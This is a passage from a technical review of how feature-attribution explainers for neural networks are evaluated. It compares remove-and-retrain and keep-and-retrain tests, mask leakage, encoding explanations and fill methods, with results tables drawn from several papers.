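Cai and colleagues ran both tests on three image datasets with ten classes each. They trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 (very small colour photographs) and an EfficientNet-B0 on STL10 (somewhat larger ones), all from random weights. They compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with random deletion. In every case, they deleted 90% of the features and retrained five times on the full altered dataset. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent.

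| Dataset and test | Intact | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, keep (higher is better) | 99.04 | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| MNIST, removal (lower is better) | 99.04 | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| CIFAR-10, keep | 94.43 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| CIFAR-10, removal | 94.43 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| STL10, keep | 80.91 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
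| STL10, removal | 80.91 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |

In the removal test, all three explainers did worse than random on every dataset, as in the 2019 result. Their ranking also varied between datasets. Integrated Gradients came last on MNIST and first on STL10, where it was 0.47 points worse than random, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs (0.83).

In the keep test, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset. On STL10 it reached 71.99%, almost 12 points above random, while the gradient did no better than random. On CIFAR-10 it led SmoothGrad by only 0.41 points, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over its five runs, so the order of those two is uncertain. Cai and colleagues' slides of March 2026 describe several widely adopted explainers as "much better than random", which fits Integrated Gradients better than the gradient in this table.

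The comparison includes no edge filter, the more demanding control in the keep test. It also does not establish that the sign caused the poor removal results. That would require repeating the removal test on the same datasets with the same full retraining, but ranking features by magnitude instead of signed score. Cai and colleagues report no such run.

### Does the keep test discriminate?

Hooker and colleagues dismissed the keep test because the explainers' accuracies were much closer together than in the removal test. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair. Six of the twelve explainers in the 2019 table give signed scores, and the other six, the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad variants, give magnitudes. With magnitudes, deleting the top-scored features also removes evidence for rival classes, so accuracy in the removal test falls much further. The wider spread in that test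 therefore came partly from mixing two kinds of score.

This argument can be checked against the 2019 accuracies. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest accuracy when a tenth of each image is left.

| Explainers compared | Birdsnap, keep | Birdsnap, removal | Food 101, keep | Food 101, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 | 74.8 |
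| Six with signed scores | 12.5 | 17.3 | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Six with magnitudes | 8.1 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Most of the removal test's advantage disappears when only explainers with signed scores are compared. Its spread is still wider in every row, but by only 2 to 5 points. In the newer experiments, the keep test had the wider spread on two of the three datasets, with 11.3 points against 10.1 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 against 5.2 on STL10. On MNIST its spread was narrower, at 4.6 points against 8.1, because two of the three explainers were already within two points of the accuracy on intact images. The keep test is therefore not always poor at distinguishing between explainers.

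Negative scores may also help explain why the two tests ranked explainers in nearly opposite orders. An explainer that separates strong evidence well puts evidence for the class at the top of a signed ranking and evidence for rival classes at the bottom, so both ends are informative. Among the six signed explainers, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.94 on Birdsnap and −1 on Food 101. Among the six that give magnitudes, it is −0.83 on Birdsnap and +0.20 on Food 101. The reversal on Birdsnap persists without negative scores, so something else must contribute to it. The groups are small and built from only three base explainers.

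### Squaring the scores

Hooker and colleagues had themselves tried removing the sign by squaring the scores of the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop before ranking the pixels, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute value. They then ran the removal test with full retraining, so only the ranking changed. Squaring improved all three explainers from worse than random to slightly better. Guided Backprop improved most, with accuracy 8.43 points lower than without squaring when 90% of the pixels were removed. They concluded that a negative signal may matter as much to a prediction as a positive one.

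This is better evidence for the sign issue than anything in the newer experiments, but it also shows that the sign explains only part of the 2019 result. It explains why three well-known explainers did worse than random deletion, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. If the two groups differed only in sign, squaring a single set of scores should have produced accuracies about as low as those of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The reply about unfair comparison is therefore only partly right, because the noise-adding explainers that give magnitudes differ from the others in more than the sign, and the removal test measures that difference too.

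### Integrated Gradients as the yardstick

To decide which test to trust, Cai and colleagues compared each test's ranking of three explainers with the ranking they expected. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it uses a reference input, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient because it smooths noisy gradients. The keep test produced the expected order on all three datasets and the removal test did not, which they count in favour of the keep test.

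Using the keep test as evidence that Integrated Gradients explains models well would be circular, because the reason for trusting the test is that it ranked Integrated Gradients first. A test that merely favours Integrated Gradients would have produced the same results as one that measures the quality of explanations. When Integrated Gradients later did little better than random on a larger network, Cai and colleagues looked for the fault in the explainer, not the test.

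Theory does not clearly predict this order either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any explainer that is complete and linear can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves. An explainer is complete if its scores sum to the change in the output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties. The theorem does not establish how often such failures happen in practice, but it shows that satisfying attractive axioms does not guarantee a good result. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained deep-learning models and concluded that importance scores are driven by how salient a feature is, not by how informative it is about the task.

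The experiments may also favor Integrated Gradients because Cai and colleagues use its reference input as the fill value for deleted features. Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that already equals the reference, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Keeping such a pixel has no effect, since deleting it would leave it unchanged. Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't use any of its 10% on these pixels as long as enough others have positive scores, while the gradient can. If the reference is black, this is a large advantage on MNIST, where most of each image is black. Cai and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that attributions only make sense relative to their reference, and that a different fill value would introduce its own bias.

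In the 2019 keep test, Hooker and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients a black reference image but filled deleted pixels with the mean colour. With a tenth of the pixels kept, SmoothGrad on the gradient beat Integrated Gradients by 2.0 points on Birdsnap and 0.95 points on Food 101. The outcome differed, but so did the networks and datasets, so the fill value may not be the reason. Still, the keep test does not always produce the ranking that theory was supposed to predict.

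Data built to have a known correct ranking would allow a check that does not depend on anyone's expectations. For example, a tester could use the 16-feature dataset of 2019 to see whether the keep test scores the true ranking higher than a corrupted one.

### Ranking by magnitude

The other remedy still uses the removal test but deletes features in order of the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues call this variant |ROAR| and present it alongside the keep test as a solution to the sign issue. In the digit example, the stroke's scores are large in both the 7s and the 1s but opposite in sign, so the tester deletes it from both and no information remains.

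The results for magnitude ranking come from a variant of the test that needs less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer. These are the accuracies in percent with 90% of the features deleted, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |
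| STL10 | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 | 13.16 |

All three explainers clearly beat random deletion on MNIST. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 11.35% in all five runs. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network probably predicted "1" for every image. On STL10 the explainers beat random deletion by about 2 points at most, and on CIFAR-10 none of them beat it. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on these datasets, so the random baseline leaves little room for improvement on STL10 and CIFAR-10, and those results neither support nor refute the remedy. The squared scores of 2019 remain the main evidence from full retraining.

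Ranking by magnitude also ignores the sign of each score. If an explainer got every sign wrong, marking all evidence for the class as evidence against it, its result would be the same as if it had got every sign right. The signed keep test would expose that mistake, because it would keep the wrong features first. But when only a small fraction of features is kept, the test ignores how the explainer ordered those with negative scores. An earlier measure without retraining, "Keep Positive" in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), makes this restriction explicit by never keeping a feature with a negative score.

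Cai and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy remains a problem under either ranking. If the model does not use a copy of a feature, the copy has a score near zero, and squaring the score leaves the copy near the bottom of the ranking.

Ranking by magnitude also doesn't stop blurred heatmaps from scoring better on the removal test. Song and colleagues worked mainly with squared scores, on CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN and the bird photographs of CUB-200. They blurred each heatmap before ranking the pixels, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in the 3-by-3 square around it. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about how the model works. Blurring nevertheless lowered removal accuracy for most explainers, which is an improvement on this test, and the effect was largest on CUB-200. The exception was Grad-CAM,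 whose heatmaps are already coarse.

The same pattern appeared without added blur. Song and colleagues measured each explainer's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores. For each dataset and deleted fraction, a linear fit to total variation accounted for 83 to 96% of the differences in removal accuracy between explainers. Deleting pixels according to a smoother heatmap removes compact areas, which a network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels as easily as scattered gaps. This might partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which seemed to delete whole objects, did well.

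## Class information in the shape of the mask

An image with deleted pixels contains information in both the values of the remaining pixels and the positions of the deleted ones. If an explainer picks different positions for different classes, a retrained network can learn to recognise the class from the pattern of deletions. Because of this effect, called mask leakage, an explainer that identifies no relevant pixels can still get perfect keep accuracy.

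### One pixel for cats and another for dogs

Suppose a model always tells cats from dogs correctly. An explainer gives its highest score to a pixel near the left edge when the model predicts "cat" and to one near the right edge when it predicts "dog". Both pixels show random background noise. If the tester keeps only the highest-scoring pixel and fills the rest with grey, every cat photo has one odd pixel on the left and every dog photo has one on the right. The retrained network classifies every photo correctly from the pixel's position, although the pixel's value contains no information about the animal.

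The same explainer fails the removal test. If it ranks the rest of the left half next for cats and the rest of the right half next for dogs, deleting the top-ranked half of each photo greys out the left half for cats and the right half for dogs. The retrained network is again always right, but in this test high accuracy counts against the explainer. Leakage therefore makes an explainer look better in the keep test and worse in the removal test.

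The penalty is deserved in this case, but a sensible explainer can receive it too. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the class is the side of the image that contains an object. A reasonable explainer marks the object and the tester deletes it, but the retrained network can still predict the class from the position of the hole. The random baseline doesn't correct for this, because random masks have the same distribution in every class and so carry no information about it.

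### Explainers that learn to encode the label

Some explainers learn to pass on the label this way without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers made of two networks. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor guesses the label from those features alone. L2X and INVASE, two well-known explainers of this kind, train both networks together to get high accuracy from few features, which is close to training them to do well on the keep test.

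Jethani and colleagues prove that this goal rewards encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution when the number of selected features is penalized selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the class in the position of its selection. When they limited L2X to one pixel per MNIST digit, its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given whole images.

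Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator network that never trains on the explainer's masks. During training, a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature, so the masks are independent of the label. If $m(x,r)$ is the input $x$ with the features hidden by the coin flips $r$, the evaluator $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\big]$$

The tester then runs the evaluator, without further training, on the features that the explainer selected. A perfectly trained evaluator would predict from the values of these features and would not have learned to infer the class from their positions. The table shows accuracy on MNIST in percent. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, whose predictor also trains on random masks. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains both networks together.

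| Explainer | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's 11.4% is about what a network would score by always predicting "1". On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy in detecting enlarged hearts similarly fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half the patients had the condition. L2X's low scores agree with the judgement of two radiologists who ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays. They put REAL-X first almost every time and L2X last on average.

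The exact figure for L2X is less reliable than the finding of a large drop. Coin flips leave about 392 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 340, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything the evaluator was trained on. This brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, which retraining was meant to solve. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but nobody could repeat that check for every subset of 784 pixels.

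They criticize remove-and-retrain, saying that the retrained model can learn the code. But the procedure they describe is keep-and-retrain, because it hides the unimportant features and trains on the selected ones. In that test, a code for the label raises the explainer's result.

EVAL-X can also fail to detect encoding. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built explanations of film reviews from the predicted label alone, by selecting the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, against 92.5% for the original model. With 100 tokens it was 92.4%. The researchers treated a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so neither selection would have counted as encoding.

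Part of that high score is fair, because words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X measures how well the selected values predict the label in the data. It does not test whether the selection is connected to the model's reasoning, and in this case it is not.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem through conditional dependence. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 when the explainer selects exactly this set. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

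$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

The explainer's choice of these features then helps to predict the label $y$, even for someone who already knows their values. In the photos above, the left-hand pixel's value is uninformative, but the explainer's choice of that pixel shows that the photo is of a cat.

Encoding can also be less obvious. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explainer that shows the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, but never the troponin value, leaves out the reason for its choice. Jethani and colleagues call features like troponin control flow features. In their three synthetic datasets, where one feature determines which others matter, L2X selected that feature only 24 to 62% of the time, while REAL-X always did.

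Puli and colleagues reduce this to three random bits, A, B and C. If C is 1, the label matches A 90% of the time, and if C is 0, it matches B 90% of the time. The explainer selects A when C is 1 and B when C is 0. They prove that this explainer gets the best possible result in the removal test, because only C and the bit that doesn't affect the label remain. The result of the keep test can be calculated from the same data. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, that a retrained model can reach with two ways of filling the gaps.

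| Data | Visible grey fill | Random bit as fill |
|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 90 | 90 |
| Only the selected bit kept | 90 | 70 |
| Selected bit deleted | 50 | 50 |

With a visible fill, the explainer passes both tests perfectly without ever selecting C. In the earlier XOR example, both tests missed a feature that was a copy of another. C has no copy and is strongly relevant, because when A and B differ, only C shows which of them to follow. The tests miss it because the explainer uses C to decide what to select, and the retrained model benefits from that choice.

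If the tester fills the gaps with random bits, the keep test detects the omission. The retrained model can no longer distinguish which of A and B is original. It is right 90% of the time when the two positions agree and 50% of the time when they differ, so keep accuracy falls to 70%. Keep accuracy would still be 90% for an explainer that selects C together with the bit that matters.

The missing feature would also lower the EVAL-X score, because the value of A alone predicts the label only 70% of the time. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding if the evaluator uses the true probabilities. Hsia and colleagues' selections do not contradict this, since they came close to the original accuracy with a trained, imperfect evaluator. But the guarantee covers only the best score. If an explainer can select only one bit, EVAL-X ranks the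 encoding explainer above one that always selects C, because C alone does not help predict the label.

To rule this out, Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a large constant (20 in their experiments) times the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the selected values. They tested STRIPE-X on images made of four patches. A coloured patch determines whether the upper or the lower animal patch decides the label, "dog" or "cat". Higher scores are better in every column. The removal score is the retrained model's average log loss, and 0.69 is the loss from guessing.

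| What the explainer selects | Removal | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal patch that decides | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The animal patch that decides, without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The same animal patch every time | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position is a code for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The removal test gives a perfect score whether or not the explainer reveals the colour. REAL-X was designed to avoid encoding, but it still encoded when it could not select enough features. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, its selections matched those in the second row on the whole dataset. They found the same pattern in explanations by the language model Llama 3. They gave it reviews that ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt asked for every word it had relied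 on, but in more than 70% of cases Llama 3 cited the adjective that described the film and left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the mask

The explainers in the 2019 tests were not trained to pass on the label, but their masks can still contain it. Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information in a retraining test. Let $C$ now be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The chain rule for mutual information gives

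$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. Feature information, which the tester wants to measure, is what the pixel values reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals. Mask information is what the pattern of deletions reveals about the class by itself. The mitigator is the part of the mask's class information that cannot be recovered from the altered image alone.

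For the photos with one noise pixel kept, feature information is 0 bits and mask information is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the original pixel is identifiable, so the mitigator is 0 and the total available to the network is 1 bit. With a fill that looks exactly like the noise pixel, the mitigator is 1 bit, so the total is 0 and keep accuracy falls to 50%.

The step from information to accuracy is looser. For two equally common classes, Rong and colleagues give the bounds

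$$\frac{I+1}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}(1-I)$$

where $I$ is the information in bits and $H_2^{-1}$ is the inverse of the binary entropy function, taken between ½ and 1. Half a bit, for example, allows a best accuracy anywhere from 75 to 89%.

One experiment measured mask information on real data by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. The masks came from eight explainers: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and in the three noise-adding wrappers. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the network recognised the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images. A second experiment tested whether a network can detect the mask in an image filled with the mean colour. A small network of three convolutional layers identified the filled pixels almost without error, so the mitigator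 must be close to zero.

A good explainer can produce a mask that reveals the class. If it marks the strokes of a handwritten 3, for example, its mask will look like a 3. But high keep accuracy then no longer shows that the kept values matter, because a network could reach nearly the same accuracy from the mask's shape alone.

### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Since an explainer that responds to the image will usually produce masks that depend on the class, Rong and colleagues try to hide the mask instead. Their fill, noisy linear imputation, assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

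$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another and must be solved together. Adding a little random noise then prevents the network from recognising filled pixels as exact averages. The small network that had identified grey pixels almost perfectly made many more mistakes with this fill.

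The table gives the retrained accuracy, in percent, for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10.

| Pixels deleted | Removal, mean fill | Removal, noisy fill | Keep, mean fill | Keep, noisy fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 69.72 | 80.88 | 81.41 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 67.52 | 81.34 | 81.31 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 60.37 | 76.86 | 72.83 |

With 90% of the pixels deleted, hiding the mask lowers accuracy in both tests, as expected if leakage had raised it. Accuracy in the keep test hardly changes at smaller fractions, where most of the image remains and the mask adds little useful information. The new fill also blurs the image, which may make training harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

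The new fill also changed the order of the explainers in the removal test. With the mean colour and up to half of the pixels deleted, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients was the best of the four Integrated Gradients variants in the keep test and the worst in the removal test. With the noisy fill, it was the best in both tests, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The order in the keep test had been the same with the mean colour.

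The table gives rank correlations for all eight explainers to show how general this is. It also includes a third fill, plausible pixels generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN).

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-10, GAN | Food 101, mean | Food 101, noisy | Food 101, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and removal, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
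| Keep and removal, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Removal, with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Keep, with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the agreement between the two retrained tests rises from about zero to 0.61. Rong and colleagues infer that leakage may cause a major share of the disagreement. The GAN results are a reason for caution, because agreement was only 0.32 even though the GAN hid the mask even better than the noisy average in their checks. Something besides the mask's visibility must therefore affect the correlation. One possibility is that the GAN adds features of its own, such as the new markings it gave a dog in one image.

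The choice of fill affects the ranking of explainers more in the removal test than in the keep test. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the rankings with the mean colour and with the noisy fill is 0.87 in the keep test and 0.68 in the removal test. On Food 101, the correlations are 0.83 and 0.48. A tester who has to use a visible fill therefore has some reason to trust the ranking from the keep test more than the one from the removal test, but this does not extend to the accuracies themselves.

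### Dropping the retraining

Filled images look more natural than images with grey holes, so they should also disrupt the original network less. With the noisy fill on CIFAR-10, ranking the explainers by the original network's accuracy gave almost the same order as retraining, with correlations of 0.84 for the removal test and 0.94 for the keep test. With the mean colour as the fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary, and they call the test that uses the noisy fill with the original network ROAD.

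Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with the mean colour and retraining. ROAD took 33.3 seconds on the same hardware, less than 1% of the time.

Skipping retraining preserves the ranking of explainers but not the accuracy. With 90% of the pixels deleted according to SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the retrained network reached 60.37% accuracy and the original one 24.55%. The filled images are still unfamiliar to the original network, so its accuracy is a poor measure of the information lost. The ranking is also less dependable on larger photographs. On Food 101, ROAD's keep and removal rankings have a correlation of −0.03, lower than when deleted pixels are filled with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues say the explainers' curves are often so close on this dataset that small differences change the order. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an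 explainer could be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

### Blurred heatmaps

The mask's shape still matters when the mask is hidden, because one large hole removes more of a picture than many small ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports this effect in tests of an explainer called InputIBA on CIFAR-10. InputIBA did slightly worse in the removal test than two explainers with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap.

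Song and colleagues examine this in the 2026 version of their paper and distinguish it from mask leakage. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information to it. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the explainer, $A$ for the heatmap and $\tilde A$ for a version that someone has altered without consulting the image or the model. Then

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

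For a given image $X$, the altered heatmap cannot reveal more about the model than the original. If it scores higher on the removal test, the improvement doesn't come from explaining the model better.

Their earlier example of two random bits, where the label equals the first, proves that this can happen. The alteration replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a little from the second, so every heatmap ranks the first bit highest. If half of the models treat the first bit as important and the other half the second, the best retrained accuracy after deleting the top bit falls from 75% to 50%, which is a perfect removal result.

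Song and colleagues do not apply the example to the keep test, but the outcome can be calculated. With the original heatmaps, the tester keeps the informative bit half of the time, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. With the altered heatmaps, the tester always keeps it, and accuracy is 100%. Destroying all the information the heatmaps carry about the model therefore improves the result in both tests.

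The blurring experiments on photographs, described earlier, compared plain and blurred heatmaps for nine explainers or baselines on three datasets at three deleted fractions, giving 81 comparisons. The table shows in how many of these blurring lowered mean accuracy, which is the better result in a removal test.

| Test | Gaussian blur | Highest score in a 3-by-3 square |
|---|---|---|
| Remove-and-retrain | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
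| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the differences are small, but their direction is consistent, and ROAD's fill does not help. Their earlier comparison of random deletions may explain this, because deleting one rectangle lowered accuracy far more than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues did not run the keep test, so the effect of blurring on keep accuracy can only be inferred. Scattered pixels sample the whole scene, while a compact patch of the same size shows only part of it. Blurring should therefore tend to lower keep accuracy, which would count against the explainer, unless it moves the patch onto the object. The 2019 keep results are consistent with this. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose masks seemed to cover whole objects, had lower keep accuracy than the plain gradient on Birdsnap and Food 101, although they did far better in the removal test.

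This is weak evidence, because those wrappers also remove the sign of the scores. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages signed scores, raised accuracy above the plain gradient's in both tests, which would not be expected from blur alone. If the inference is right, though, the shape of the mask is another reason for the two tests to rank explainers in opposite orders, and no choice of fill value would remove this effect.

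### What to put in the gaps

Cai and colleagues object to filling the gaps with anything other than the attribution's reference, because attributions only make sense relative to that reference. Suppose a model's output is the total brightness of an image, and a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in an evenly bright area. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the pixel a score of 0.9. If the tester replaces the pixel with an average of its neighbours, its brightness stays at about 0.9 and the output hardly changes. This replacement tests a different change from the one the score describes, so the small effect doesn't show that the pixel was unimportant.

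The objection is strongest for ROAD, which runs the original model on the filled images. It is weaker when the tester retrains, because a new network has no connection to the old reference and the fill only has to remove the pixel's information. It doesn't apply to the gradient or SmoothGrad, which have no reference.

Using a uniform colour as both the reference and the fill usually makes the mask visible. Black is partly an exception on MNIST, where a deleted background pixel looks the same as an untouched one. Cai and colleagues use the reference as the fill in their keep test, so some of Integrated Gradients' lead in that test could come from the positions of the pixels it keeps. Researchers could measure how much by training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did.

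A fill that hides every gap would not solve the sign problem, because the problem also arises from deletions that depend on the class. If the downward stroke survives only in the 7s, a network can use the stroke to identify them without recognising any filled pixels.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that the noisy fill also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike. The columns of a table have no such neighbours. GOAR subtracts the whole heatmap from the image rather than replacing individual features. It then adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to turn the result back into a plausible example. Without this last step, a retrained network could recognise the class from traces of the subtracted heatmap, which is another form of leakage. Park and colleagues applied the method to tables as well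 as images. Cai and colleagues reply that using a generative model means the tester no longer has precise control over what has changed.

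## The retrained model and the model being explained

Both tests measure the accuracy of a retrained network, but the attribution scores being evaluated describe the original network, whatever fill value is used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2019. The retrained network has the same architecture but different weights, and it may learn from features that the original did not use.

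### What each outcome establishes

Hooker and colleagues defended the removal test by considering both possible results. If accuracy falls, they think the deleted features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy holds, either the model could not use the deleted feature or another feature carries the same information, as with the copied feature discussed earlier. Their example of a feature the model could not use is one with a nonlinear relation to the label, which a linear model can't use before or after retraining.

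The first case is the strongest. On ImageNet, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68%. Networks retrained without the 90% of pixels ranked highest by VarGrad, applied to the gradient, reached only 10.41%. If the original had relied only on the remaining pixels, a new network could have learned to do the same and reached about 76%, so the original must have used some of the deleted pixels. This reasoning assumes that retraining comes close to the best possible accuracy, and it doesn't identify which deleted pixels mattered. Even a ranking that ignores the model can produce a large fall in accuracy, as Song and colleagues' random rectangles did.

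The defence is weaker when accuracy holds, because a network that could have used a feature may not have done so. It also doesn't carry over to the keep test, where high accuracy doesn't show that the original model relied on the kept pixels. Low accuracy in the keep test is more informative, because if the original model had relied only on those pixels, a new network could have learned something from them too.

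| Result after retraining | What follows about the original model |
|---|---|
| Removal test, accuracy falls | It used at least some of the deleted features |
| Removal test, accuracy holds | Nothing certain, since the deleted features may have substitutes |
| Keep test, accuracy holds | Nothing certain, since it may have used the discarded features |
| Keep test, accuracy falls | It used at least some of the discarded features |

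The result that counts as success is therefore informative about the original model in the removal test, but not in the keep test.

### Pixels that only one network can use

An experiment on CIFAR-10 illustrates the problem. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a trained network to make its usual prediction. Starting from a whole image, they masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence. They kept the last 5%, about 51 of 1,024 pixels.

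Four participants shown only these pixels identified the object 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown whole images. A ResNet18 network, however, scored 94.76% on the pixels it had selected and 95.17% on whole images. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, which amounts to a keep-and-retrain test. The new ResNet18s reached 94.96%, compared with 51.27% for networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels.

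Without retraining, the same pixels were of little use to other networks. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random initialization, classified only 25.8% of the images correctly from the first network's pixels. The figure was 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16.

If someone presented the first network's pixels as an explanation of the second, keep-and-retrain would still give about 95%, because the result depends on the pixels and the labels, not on which network the explanation is meant to describe. The 25.8% may understate what the two networks have in common, since an image with 95% of its pixels masked is unfamiliar to both. But the first network could still classify such images when the unmasked pixels had been selected using that network.

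Carter and colleagues also trained each architecture on pixels that another had selected. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks in percent.

| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole images) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

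They conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical signals that any of the architectures can learn. But in the table, accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than on which one learned from them. A ResNet20 even does better with 51 pixels from a ResNet18 than with whole images. Those pixels cannot contain more information about the object than the image they come from, so the selection probably also passes on the ResNet18's own prediction, which would be another case of encoding.

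The results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the standard version trained on whole images. The sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, and were in the sky for a traffic light. An explainer that highlights such pixels may describe the network correctly. But Carter and colleagues warn that a network trained on the small subsets may not rely on the same features as one trained on whole images.

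*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar gap between what language models predict and what they use to predict it. The paper examines whether researchers can use open models to explain the predictions of closed ones. Across ten pairs of open models, the two models agreed more in their predictions than in their attributions throughout the later layers. They could attend to the same words and still differ in how those words affected the output. A network and its retrained copy are more alike than most of these pairs, so the gap may be smaller for them, but similar accuracy is still poor evidence that they use the same features.

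### Retraining less of the network

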